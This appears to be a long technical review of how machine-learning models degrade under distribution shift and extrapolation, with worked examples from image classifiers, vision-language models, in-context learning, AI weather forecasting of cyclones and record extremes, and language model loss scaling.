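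In one test, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on images with generated snow, rain and fog. As they made the weather stronger, accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, and fog reduced it most. Someone who tested only at the lower scales could have concluded that weather had little effect on accuracy.

Because each series of pictures shows the same scene, researchers can also find the failure point of each image. They start with the clean picture, increase the scale, and record the first scale at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. A histogram of these values shows whether the failures are spread out or bunched together. The scale increases in steps, so a failure point of 1.5 means that the first error occurred above 1.0, the previous step, and no later than 1.5. The failure point also doesn't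 show whether the classifier becomes correct again at higher scales.

Under snow, failures increased gradually over the range, whereas with cartoon style most occurred at around 1.5. The researchers suggest that the classifiers may have started to answer "comic book", one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If so, the sudden failure is partly due to the list of possible answers. A classifier without that option might have kept recognising the animal beyond that point, though nobody seems to have tested this.

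The pattern also depended on the model. As pictures became more like paintings, a transformer called DeiT3 failed gradually, while ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had a sharp peak of failures at a painting scale of 1.5. An older transformer lost less accuracy than the other models at a low scale and more at a high one. Model rankings changed in a similar way when the researchers lowered the contrast of ordinary ImageNet photographs in seven steps, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

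Averages over all 14 shifts show how much a single score can hide.

| Model | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| ConvNeXt (base size) | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| CLIP (large transformer) | 87% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |

ResNet-50 and CLIP have almost the same average accuracy. ResNet-50 is the better choice if the shift will stay mild, but CLIP is 10 points more accurate at the strongest scale. CLIP is also more accurate than ConvNeXt at that scale, although it is less accurate than ConvNeXt on unshifted images and on average.

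### A steady decline with distance

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, found a much steadier decline. They also used an image generator, but varied the random numbers it starts from instead of the description. Each picture comes from a list of these numbers, called its code, and similar codes give similar pictures. Codes can be treated as points on a sphere with thousands of dimensions. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on pictures from one half of this sphere and tested them on pictures from a half centred on a different point.

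This gives a natural definition of shift intensity as the share of the test distribution's range that lies outside the training range:

intensity = 1 − (size of the overlap) / (size of the test range).

Turning a hemisphere by 45 degrees leaves a quarter of it outside the original, so the shift intensity is 0.25. At 90 degrees, the intensity is 0.5.

The generated pictures looked much like CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images at every intensity, and the changes were often hard to see. Still, all the classifiers became less accurate as the intensity rose. Friedman and Chowers then measured the distance from each test image to the most similar training image and averaged these distances. The loss of accuracy was mostly linear in this average distance.

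How quickly accuracy fell depended on the training data. Training on randomly altered copies of the images slowed the decline, though accuracy still fell by around 10%. Doubling the number of training images from the same half of the sphere made almost no difference, but using images from the whole sphere eliminated the decline.

A steady decline in accuracy can hide sudden failures on individual images. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of images inside its training range and 60% of those outside, with a sharp drop at the edge. At intensities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, its accuracy over the whole test set would be 82.5%, 75% and 67.5%. The decline is linear because each step replaces the same number of images inside the range with images outside it.

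Mixing of this kind is probably not the main cause of the decline in this experiment. Each code lies halfway between a random direction and the hemisphere's centre, and in thousands of dimensions almost all random directions are nearly at right angles to any given centre. The codes therefore form a narrow band instead of filling the hemispheres evenly, and moving the centre moves the whole band. This is closer to the boundary-crossing model, in which the middle of the S-shaped curve is also nearly straight. Such a curve could easily look linear over the range of distances the researchers tested.

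Friedman and Chowers connect their result to Taori and colleagues' finding that many models lose accuracy in a consistent way between two datasets. That finding describes a trend across models at one shift, rather than how accuracy falls as a shift gets stronger.

### Graded tests for models trained on web data

LAION-C, by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind NoisyMNIST), tests web-trained models on six distortions that are rare even on the web, each at five levels. The next table gives the accuracy of a large web-trained transformer on four of the distortions. With 16 classes, guessing would give about 6%.

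| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% |
| Bent vertical strips | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% |
| Shifted segments and colours ("glitches") | 95.9% | 86.2% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% |

Two of these curves seem to drop suddenly, possibly because their levels are unevenly spaced. For the checkerboard, accuracy is nearly flat for four levels and then falls by 34 points. Brightness changes by 125 to 150 units at level 4 and by 150 to 255 at level 5, so the last step is far larger than the one before. With more levels in between, the decline might look gradual.

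The drop for the mosaics is harder to explain by the size of the steps. The tiles are 4, 6, 8, 16 and 28 pixels wide at the five levels. Accuracy falls by 36 points between levels 2 and 3, when the tiles grow by only two pixels. The tiles also grow by two pixels between levels 1 and 2, which is a larger increase in proportion, but accuracy falls by only half as much.

The overall shape of LAION-C's curves is weak evidence about how models fail in general, because the researchers chose the intermediate levels so that accuracy would decline gradually. Comparisons at the same level are more informative. Fine-tuning on the same distortions raised the transformer's accuracy at level 5 from 19.4% to 90.0% on the vertical strips and from 56.6% to 92.5% on the checkerboard, so most of the fall on these two came from the model's unfamiliarity with them. On the strongest mosaics, accuracy after fine-tuning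 reached only 47.7%.

More recent tests use vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with 42 kinds of distortion at low, medium and high severity, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down. On MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the picture, accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point for 64% to 91% of the mild distortions, depending on the model.

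A few distortions lowered accuracy much more than their severity would suggest. Averaged over nine models, mild "glass blur", which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. A strong reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points, even though it makes the picture look far worse to a person. The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from distortions that resample the picture or bend its geometry. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these disturb the small square patches into which most of the models divide an image.

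Glass blur also did less damage at medium severity than at low severity, and even less at high severity. Rescaling the severity levels can't remove this reversal, so their order, which is based on how bad the pictures look to people, must be wrong for these models.

Smaller reversals call for more caution because they may be due to chance. Saxena and colleagues argue that they can't be, since the distortions are exactly repeatable, but repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show what would happen with different ones. The test used 869 questions from MMBench, so one percentage point is about nine questions. The second benchmark, MMMU-Pro, had 532 questions, and removing the pictures altogether lowered accuracy there by only about 12 points on average. With so small a range, it is hard to measure how accuracy changes as the distortion gets stronger. One model scored about half a point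 higher with distorted pictures than with clean ones.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, and recorded the probability each model gave to every option. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, but the probabilities often became less reliable at the same time.

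Accuracy can rise in this way because its change depends only on how many wrong answers become right minus how many right answers become wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If mild blur makes five right answers wrong and seven wrong answers right, accuracy rises to 62%, although 12 answers have changed and the model has become less stable. To detect this instability, Sui and colleagues measured the gap between the probability of the chosen answer and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. A model that gives the right answer with 90% probability has a gap of 0.1. If corruption lowers the probability to 40% but the answer stays the same, the gap grows to 0.6 while accuracy doesn't change.

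Their benchmark exaggerates how often this happens. They kept 849 of 4,000 candidate questions, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers as the corruption got stronger. Answers to ordinary questions would presumably be more stable. Still, under the boundary-crossing model, we would expect support for the right answer to fall before the answer changes. Under a mild shift, many examples move closer to the boundary but few cross it, so accuracy can look almost unchanged even when much of the margin has gone.

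## Inputs and tasks outside the training range

A strong enough shift can take the test data outside the training range, where the training data no longer limit what a network does. Even so, the error sometimes starts near zero at the edge of the range and grows gradually, and sometimes it hardly grows. The outcome depends on the network's built-in assumptions and on how much of the possible range its training covered.

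### Why training data leave the answer open

Many functions can fit the same measurements and still differ everywhere else. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with sin(x) and a polynomial that approximates it:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

Between −π and π, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial around 0 never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π. Training data from between −π and π therefore do little to determine which curve a network follows outside that range.

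Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can tell two such functions apart. Suppose there are n measurements from the training range, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the root-mean-square difference between the functions in that range is ε. No method of choosing between them can guarantee the right choice with a probability above

Φ(√n × ε / 2σ).

For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 1,000 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, which is little better than chance. Cross-validation can't overcome this limit because the held-out data come from the same range as the rest.

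Reaching 95% would take about 50,000 measurements from the training range, but only about a dozen at x = 4, just outside it, where the functions differ by almost 0.1. A few labelled examples from slightly beyond the training range can therefore be more informative than a very large number from inside it.

Without noise, the training data can in principle distinguish the two functions, but a network can still learn the wrong one. When Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on exact values of the sine, its average error, as a percentage of the sine's average size, was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network trained with sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs build in the assumption that the function repeats every 2π, so x = 7 is treated the same as x ≈ 0.72, which is inside the training range.

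A model can also pick up an assumption from pretraining, and that assumption may be wrong. TimesFM, a pretrained model for forecasting time series, was given data from the polynomial but continued them as if they came from the sine. Its error was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

### A straight line in place of a curve

In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If the network has a single input x, its output plotted against x is a chain of straight segments. Training positions the bends to fit the data, and beyond the last bend the output continues in a straight line.

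Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted such a network to x² for x between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so the network continues along roughly the line

9 + 6(x − 3) = 6x − 9.

Its error is then x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)².

| x | True value, x² | Network, 6x − 9 | Error | Error relative to x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 6% |
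| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 | 49% |

The slope of a real network's last segment will differ a little from 6, but any straight line eventually moves away from a parabola. The error grows smoothly from zero at the edge of the training range, with the square of the distance from the edge, so a few measurements just outside the range would be enough to forecast the error further out.

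More data from inside the training range would not help outside it. Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points for a 12-unit network from 5 to 150, which lowered the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the positions of the bends, and the line beyond the last one stayed straight.

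A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side of the training data and 23 on the other. Its error on x² eventually exceeds the ReLU network's because the true value keeps growing, although Rocha and colleagues call levelling off a gentler failure. If the sigmoid network stayed near those levels, its error at x = 10 would be almost 80, compared with 49 for the ReLU network. A network of GELU units, which are common in transformers, again gave nearly straight lines far from the data. Its outputs at x = 200 and x = −200 were between 1,100 and 1,200, whereas x² is 40,000.

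A ReLU network can also extrapolate almost perfectly. The absolute value |x| consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a network trained on an interval around zero can continue both lines correctly at any distance. This works only if the training data include every bend in the function. A network could represent a zigzag with fifty teeth exactly, but it could not learn the whole zigzag from data that cover only three of them.

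### Drift toward a constant

Networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often behave differently. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues summarise, found that the outputs of these networks tend to drift toward a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. Kang and colleagues observed this drift across eight datasets, in convolutional networks and transformers, and with several loss functions.

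If the loss is squared error, the best constant prediction is the average training target. For x² between −3 and 3, that average is 3, so a network whose output had reached this constant would have an error of 97 at x = 10.

For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the best constant prediction is the label frequencies in the training data. In the larger camera-trap benchmark, about a third of the photographs were empty. If a classifier trained on them made this constant prediction for all photographs far from the training data, it would give each one a probability of about one third of being empty. It would therefore label them all "empty", unless some species was more common in the training data. Its accuracy would then equal the share of these photographs that were empty.

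Rocha and colleagues attribute the two behaviours to differences between the networks. A regression network without normalisation layers has nothing to limit its output. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, and normalisation layers keep its internal values bounded. With high-dimensional inputs, a very unfamiliar image may also activate few of the learned features, so the output comes mostly from fixed bias terms.

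The drift is only a tendency, even for classifiers. Rocha and colleagues also cite a proof that ReLU classifiers can assign one class a probability close to 1 far from the training data. This happens when the score for that class grows faster than the others as the input moves away in a straight line.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee about them needs extra assumptions. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2021), for example, assumes that the relations between the variables are linear and that future shifts resemble those in the training data.

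The method needs an "anchor", a recorded variable that causes shifts within the training data, such as which hospital each patient attended. It splits a linear model's prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder. If B is the mean square of the part that the anchor predicts and W is the mean square of the remainder, ordinary regression minimises W + B. Anchor regression instead minimises

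W + γB,

where the user chooses γ. For γ of at least 1, this sum is the model's worst mean squared error under any shift up to √γ times as strong as those the anchor caused in training, and in the same directions.

Suppose one model has W = 1.0 and B = 0.10, and another has W = 1.2 and B = 0.02. The first has a lower error on data like the training data, 1.10 compared with 1.22. To protect against shifts up to three times as strong, the user sets γ to 9. The worst-case errors are then 1.90 and 1.38, so the second model is the safer choice.

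The error bound grows with the square of the shift's strength, so it rises smoothly. But it doesn't apply to deep networks, to shifts in directions the anchor never affected, or to shifts that change the relations between the variables.

Other guarantees do cover some deep networks. The distance-based bounds described earlier add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, so they become uninformative under large shifts. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, avoid this penalty by making strong assumptions about the function the network must learn. Their bound applies to every point in a region that extends beyond the training range, however the test inputs are distributed within it.

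In their setting, each training input lies between −1 and 1, and the test inputs can lie between −ω and ω. The function must be holomorphic, a strong form of smoothness that requires it to extend to complex numbers and have a power series around every point. It must also vary slowly enough with its inputs, and depend less and less on the later ones if there are many. If the range grows by the same factor for every input, the main condition is

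[(ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1] × b < ε.

Here b is the sum of how rapidly the function may vary with each input, and ε is an allowance that depends on how smooth the function is. If we ignore logarithms and noise, the error with m training examples is at most proportional to m^(1 − 1/p), where p is between 0 and 1.

For p = ½, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the term in square brackets is 2.8 for a range 10% wider than in training, 17 for one 50% wider and 51 for one twice as wide. For the same allowance, b must therefore be about 18 times smaller for a doubled range than for one extended by 10%.

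The sine and the polynomial are both holomorphic, so smoothness alone is not enough to choose between them. But they differ slightly inside the training range, so one could tell them apart with enough accurate data. Noise makes this harder and adds a separate term to the bound.

The theorem applies only to polynomials and to particular families of tanh networks that can approximate them, so it does not contradict the failure of the ReLU network on x². Adcock and colleagues also trained an ordinary fully connected network to predict the weight of an aircraft wing from its design. As they added training examples, the error outside the training range kept falling, though more slowly than inside it. The Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions was large, so a bound based on that distance would have been much higher than the observed error.

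Extreme value theory makes an assumption about the frequency of rare events instead. For many kinds of data, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow

P(X > u + z, given X > u) = (1 + ξz/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s is a scale and ξ controls how quickly very large values become rare. Researchers estimate both from moderately extreme data and use them to calculate how often more extreme values should occur. The results can be very sensitive to ξ. Suppose s is 1.5 °C and we want to know how often a day above the threshold exceeds it by more than 6 °C. The answer is about one day in 165 for ξ = −0.1, but one in 29 for ξ = 0.1.

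### Training on part of a sphere

A network's behaviour outside its training range can also change suddenly when that range widens past a threshold. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found such a threshold with small transformers. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

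Each task was a linear rule with ten weights w, which turned an input x into an output y = w·x. The weights always had a total length of 1, so each task was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The experiment had three steps:

1. Goddard and colleagues chose one point on the sphere as a pole and drew training tasks only from a cap around it. They trained 12 transformers, with caps reaching from 15° to 180° from the pole in steps of 15°. The 180° cap is the whole sphere.
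2. Each prompt contained 50 inputs and their outputs under one task, except for the last output, which the transformer had to predict.
3. They tested each transformer on tasks from narrow bands at different angles from the pole, including tasks almost opposite it.

Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well only on tasks inside their own cap. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well on the whole sphere, including the part left out of training. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the outputs raised the threshold to about 135°. These angles are approximate because the caps grew in steps of 15°.

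Whether a transformer fails depends on how broad its training was as well as how far the test task lies from the training range. Without noise, a transformer trained on a 135° cap succeeds on a task at 175°, while one trained on a 60° cap fails on a task at 100°, even though both tasks lie 40° beyond the edge of their training caps.

The transition was not completely abrupt, because transformers trained on caps of 45° or more already did somewhat better outside their cap than a method limited to tasks inside it. They could also handle tasks with weight vectors shorter than 1, although every weight vector in training had a length of exactly 1.

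Neither reducing the number of layers from ten to two or three nor changing the number of dimensions moved the threshold. A 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of possible tasks. The training still had to be broad, since in ten dimensions it could omit only about 6% of the possible tasks.

The threshold did vary with the type of task:

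| Type of task | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| Linear regression without noise | 120° |
| Linear regression with noise | 135° |
| Classification with a linear boundary | 135° |
| Small nonlinear network, each layer's weights on a separate sphere | 135° |
| Small nonlinear network, all weights on one sphere | 60° |

Generalisation also depended on the number of training tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 different tasks. With too few tasks, a transformer memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. With more tasks from a narrow cap, it succeeded on new tasks inside the cap but not outside. With many tasks from a wide cap, it succeeded both inside and outside it.

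The transformers succeeded outside their cap because they had not learned the ideal solution for their training tasks. An ideal Bayesian method gives no probability to tasks outside the cap, so with many examples it would converge to the nearest task inside. For a 135° cap and a task at 175°, the nearest task is 40° away, so the ideal method would have a squared error of 2 − 2cos(40°), or about 0.47, while the transformer's error was close to zero.

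Narrow training helped on tasks inside the cap, though. Ordinary least squares can't determine ten weights from fewer than ten examples. With so few, the transformers trained on small caps predicted better than least squares because they relied on the new task being similar to the training tasks.

The shift here was unusually simple because the inputs kept the same distribution and, in the main experiment, the rule was always linear. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers failed on unfamiliar inputs or on test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

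Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of such results in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They analyse a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer that is easier to study mathematically. Their training tasks come from several groups, each occupying a few of the possible directions. They prove that the trained model can handle any task in the span of these groups, meaning any weighted sum of training tasks, even if nothing like it occurred in training. Outside the span, the error depends on the angle between the new task and the span.

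For example, suppose all the training tasks lie along a north–south line or an east–west line. A task that points north-east is far from every training task but inside their span, so the model should handle it. A task that points partly upward is outside the span. If the model ignored the upward part completely, a task of length 1 at an angle θ to the ground would have a squared error of sin²θ, which grows smoothly from 0.03 at 10° to 0.25 at 30° and 1 at 90°.

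This doesn't seem to explain the 120° threshold, although Kwon and colleagues present their theory partly as an account of that experiment. Even a 15° cap contains ten linearly independent tasks, so it spans the whole space. If only the span mattered, every transformer in the experiment should have succeeded on the whole sphere.

### Cyclones and broken records

Weather forecasting is a practical test because AI models learn from a few decades of past weather, and the most dangerous events may be stronger than any in that period. On average, AI models now forecast tropical cyclones (which include hurricanes and typhoons) very well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model, predicted the path, strength and size of cyclones from 2023 to 2025 as accurately, on average, as leading operational models did in forecasts made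 at least a day later.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) compares WeatherNext 2, a more general model from Google DeepMind, with the main physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for a storm's position in about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that the researchers could compare. It also located the strongest winds more accurately, but it underestimated their speed, which the physics-based ensemble predicted better.

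The weak winds may come partly from the training data. WeatherNext 2 was trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. The wind speeds in the model's forecasts stayed close to those in ERA5 even after fine-tuning on a more accurate source. The weak winds are therefore not clear evidence of a failure to extrapolate. The comparison also included every storm that reached hurricane strength, most of which were probably no stronger than storms in the training data.

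In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on data without cyclones of category 3 to 5, the strongest categories. Others were trained on data without such cyclones in the North Atlantic or in the western Pacific. They tested every version on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

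All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. The results were more promising when the training data included strong storms from another region, because the model could apply some of what it had learned from them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* discusses similar transfer for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

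FourCastNet is an older model that gives a single forecast, so newer models might do better at the same test. Repeating the test on them would require retraining each one on data that exclude strong storms. Most other studies instead test whether existing models can forecast record-breaking weather.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model on days when heat, cold or wind at a location broke the record set there between 1979 and 2017. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, especially when a record was broken by a wide margin. The researchers concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

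But even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would underestimate temperatures by more the further they exceeded the record. Suppose the temperature's difference from its seasonal average has a predictable part with a variance of 16 and an unpredictable part with a variance of 4, both normally distributed. The best forecast of the average is the predictable part. On days that turn out to be t degrees above the seasonal average, this forecast falls short by 4/(16 + 4), or a fifth, of t on average. This fraction is the same below and above the record. If the old record is 12 degrees above the seasonal average, the average shortfall is 2.4 degrees on days that equal the record and 3.6 degrees on days that beat it by 6 degrees.

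Models trained to minimise squared error learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. A single run of a physics-based model represents one possible outcome, so it predicts extremes more often, including ones that don't happen. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that the physics-based model typically does better when researchers evaluate only days with an extreme, and that AI models generally do better when false alarms count heavily. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model and found that the AI models usually carried more information about extremes, including record-breaking ones.

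Comparing ensembles avoids much of this problem, because both kinds of model then forecast a range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%. WeatherNext 2 still had better overall scores for predicting records, so the correction removed only part of its advantage.

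Some of these 2022 records may have been within WeatherNext 2's training range. Wessel and colleagues defined a record by the weather from 1979 to 2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that forecast 2022 had trained on data up to 2021, which may have included higher temperatures at the same locations.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used records up to 2021 and also measured how far each one was exceeded, in units of the usual year-to-year variation in the most extreme value for that place and month. It compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using a score that counts both missed extremes and false alarms. For two-day heat forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better at the old record and 55% to 62% better at two units beyond it.

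This growing advantage is limited evidence of better forecasts during real heatwaves. Only 28 of the observations were more than two units beyond the heat record, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the advantage came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ensemble's.

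The evidence for extreme cold is stronger. On the 203 observations more than two units beyond the cold record, WeatherNext 2's error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. The wind results were mixed. In ten-day forecasts, at two units beyond the record, two of the AI ensembles scored about 5% worse than the physics-based one, and a third, a small version of another model, did worse at every margin.

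The choice of reference data also affected the results. The main comparison used ERA5 as the truth, which may favour models trained on it. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used ECMWF's operational data instead, three of the four AI ensembles generally did worse than the physics-based one at the old heat record, although most did better further above it.

They also point out that a local record may not be new to a model trained on global data. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the model may have learned from similar weather there. Success on local records therefore does not contradict FourCastNet's failure when its training data contained no strong cyclones anywhere.

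Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) studied rarer events in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from a simplified physics-based climate model, then compared the two models' heatwaves over France and the American Midwest. They took the true frequencies from 50,000 physics-based simulations. When the AI model generated weather by itself, it gave the wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected about once a decade, which are common enough to appear in its training data.

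Its short-term forecasts were still good enough to identify which physics-based simulations were heading toward a heatwave. Lancelin and colleagues used these forecasts to copy the simulations most likely to produce one and stop the others. With 400 simulations at a time, this method gave accurate frequencies even for heatwaves expected once in tens of thousands of years. Extreme value theory, applied to 400 ordinary simulations, gave ranges that included the true frequencies but were up to four times as wide as those from this method.

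## Language models: smooth trends and sudden failures

Language models follow smooth trends when researchers measure the probabilities the models give to text, but often seem to fail suddenly when only completely correct answers count. Both the scoring and real failures on unfamiliar tasks contribute to this contrast.

### Loss on one text collection predicts loss on another

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always one half, the loss is 0.69. A lower loss is better, but even a perfect model would have some loss because text is never fully predictable.

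Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text and code. They found that a model's loss on one collection predicts its loss on another through a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on collections x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses it could reach on them with unlimited size and unlimited data from its own training collection. K and κ are constants fitted to the results. The power law is "shifted" because it applies to the excess loss, L − E, instead of the whole loss. Plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, the excess losses form a straight line with slope κ.

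Suppose K is 1 and a model's excess loss on x is also 1. If κ = 2, removing the first half of this excess lowers the loss on y by 0.75, and removing the second half lowers it by 0.25. If κ = 0.5, the reductions are 0.29 and 0.71. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found diminishing returns (κ above 1) when models trained on web pages with little code were tested on code. On multiple-choice questions, κ was often below 1, so later improvements in training loss helped more than earlier ones.

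The curves also extrapolated well to models trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest ones in the fit. But even when the loss is predictable, a model trained on ordinary web pages can have a much higher minimum loss on code than a model trained on code, no matter how large the web-trained model is.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) investigated what moves these curves. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and changed one part of the training setup at a time. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, also had almost no effect. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually had a small effect. Changing the training data moved the curves a long way, and even removing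 duplicates from one collection moved them slightly.

The table shows average losses for models with about 420 million parameters, after training on roughly 8 billion tokens.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on five text collections | Loss on five question benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
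| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |

Models trained on The Pile predicted text best on average, but models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on the questions. They led The Pile models there by at least 0.64, while the two architectures never differed by more than 0.16. More than half of that lead comes from one benchmark, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, so it may not extend to every kind of question.

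These results resemble "accuracy on the line" in vision, where training data also mattered more than architecture. They share its limitation that each curve compares many models under one fixed shift. However, some models from another group, which use the same weights for their first and last layers, fell on a different curve.

### From loss to correct answers

A model's loss can fall for a long time before its accuracy rises. Mamba never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, yet Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 10% and one of the wrong options 40%. If the right option rises to 30% and the wrong one stays at 40%, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the model still chooses the wrong option. Accuracy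 changes only when the right option overtakes the most probable wrong one, and if this happens on many questions at about the same time, accuracy jumps.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they are trained on the same mix of data, even when their architectures are randomised. But ability does not always change predictably with loss, and sometimes it gets worse as loss improves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved problem. A good forecast of loss may therefore be of little use for predicting when a model will start to answer correctly.

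### Familiar steps in a new combination

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied sudden failures in a setting where they knew all the training data. They built DataAlchemy, an environment in which small language models learn to transform strings of letters. There are two main operations:

- **Replace** changes each letter to the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY.
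- **Move** takes the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

Each task combines two operations. For "replace, then move", a model has to write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN. Writing out intermediate steps is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

The models got every example right when the test used combinations of operations from training. When the researchers trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, only 0.01% of the solutions were fully correct, even though the models had practised both operations.

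The models failed because they repeated the sequences of operations they had seen in training. When the training data left out "replace, then replace", a model correctly turned APPL into NCCY but then applied "move", because "move" had always followed "replace". Even the 0.01% they got right was luck. For ANAN, both operations give NANA, so the wrong operation leads to the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

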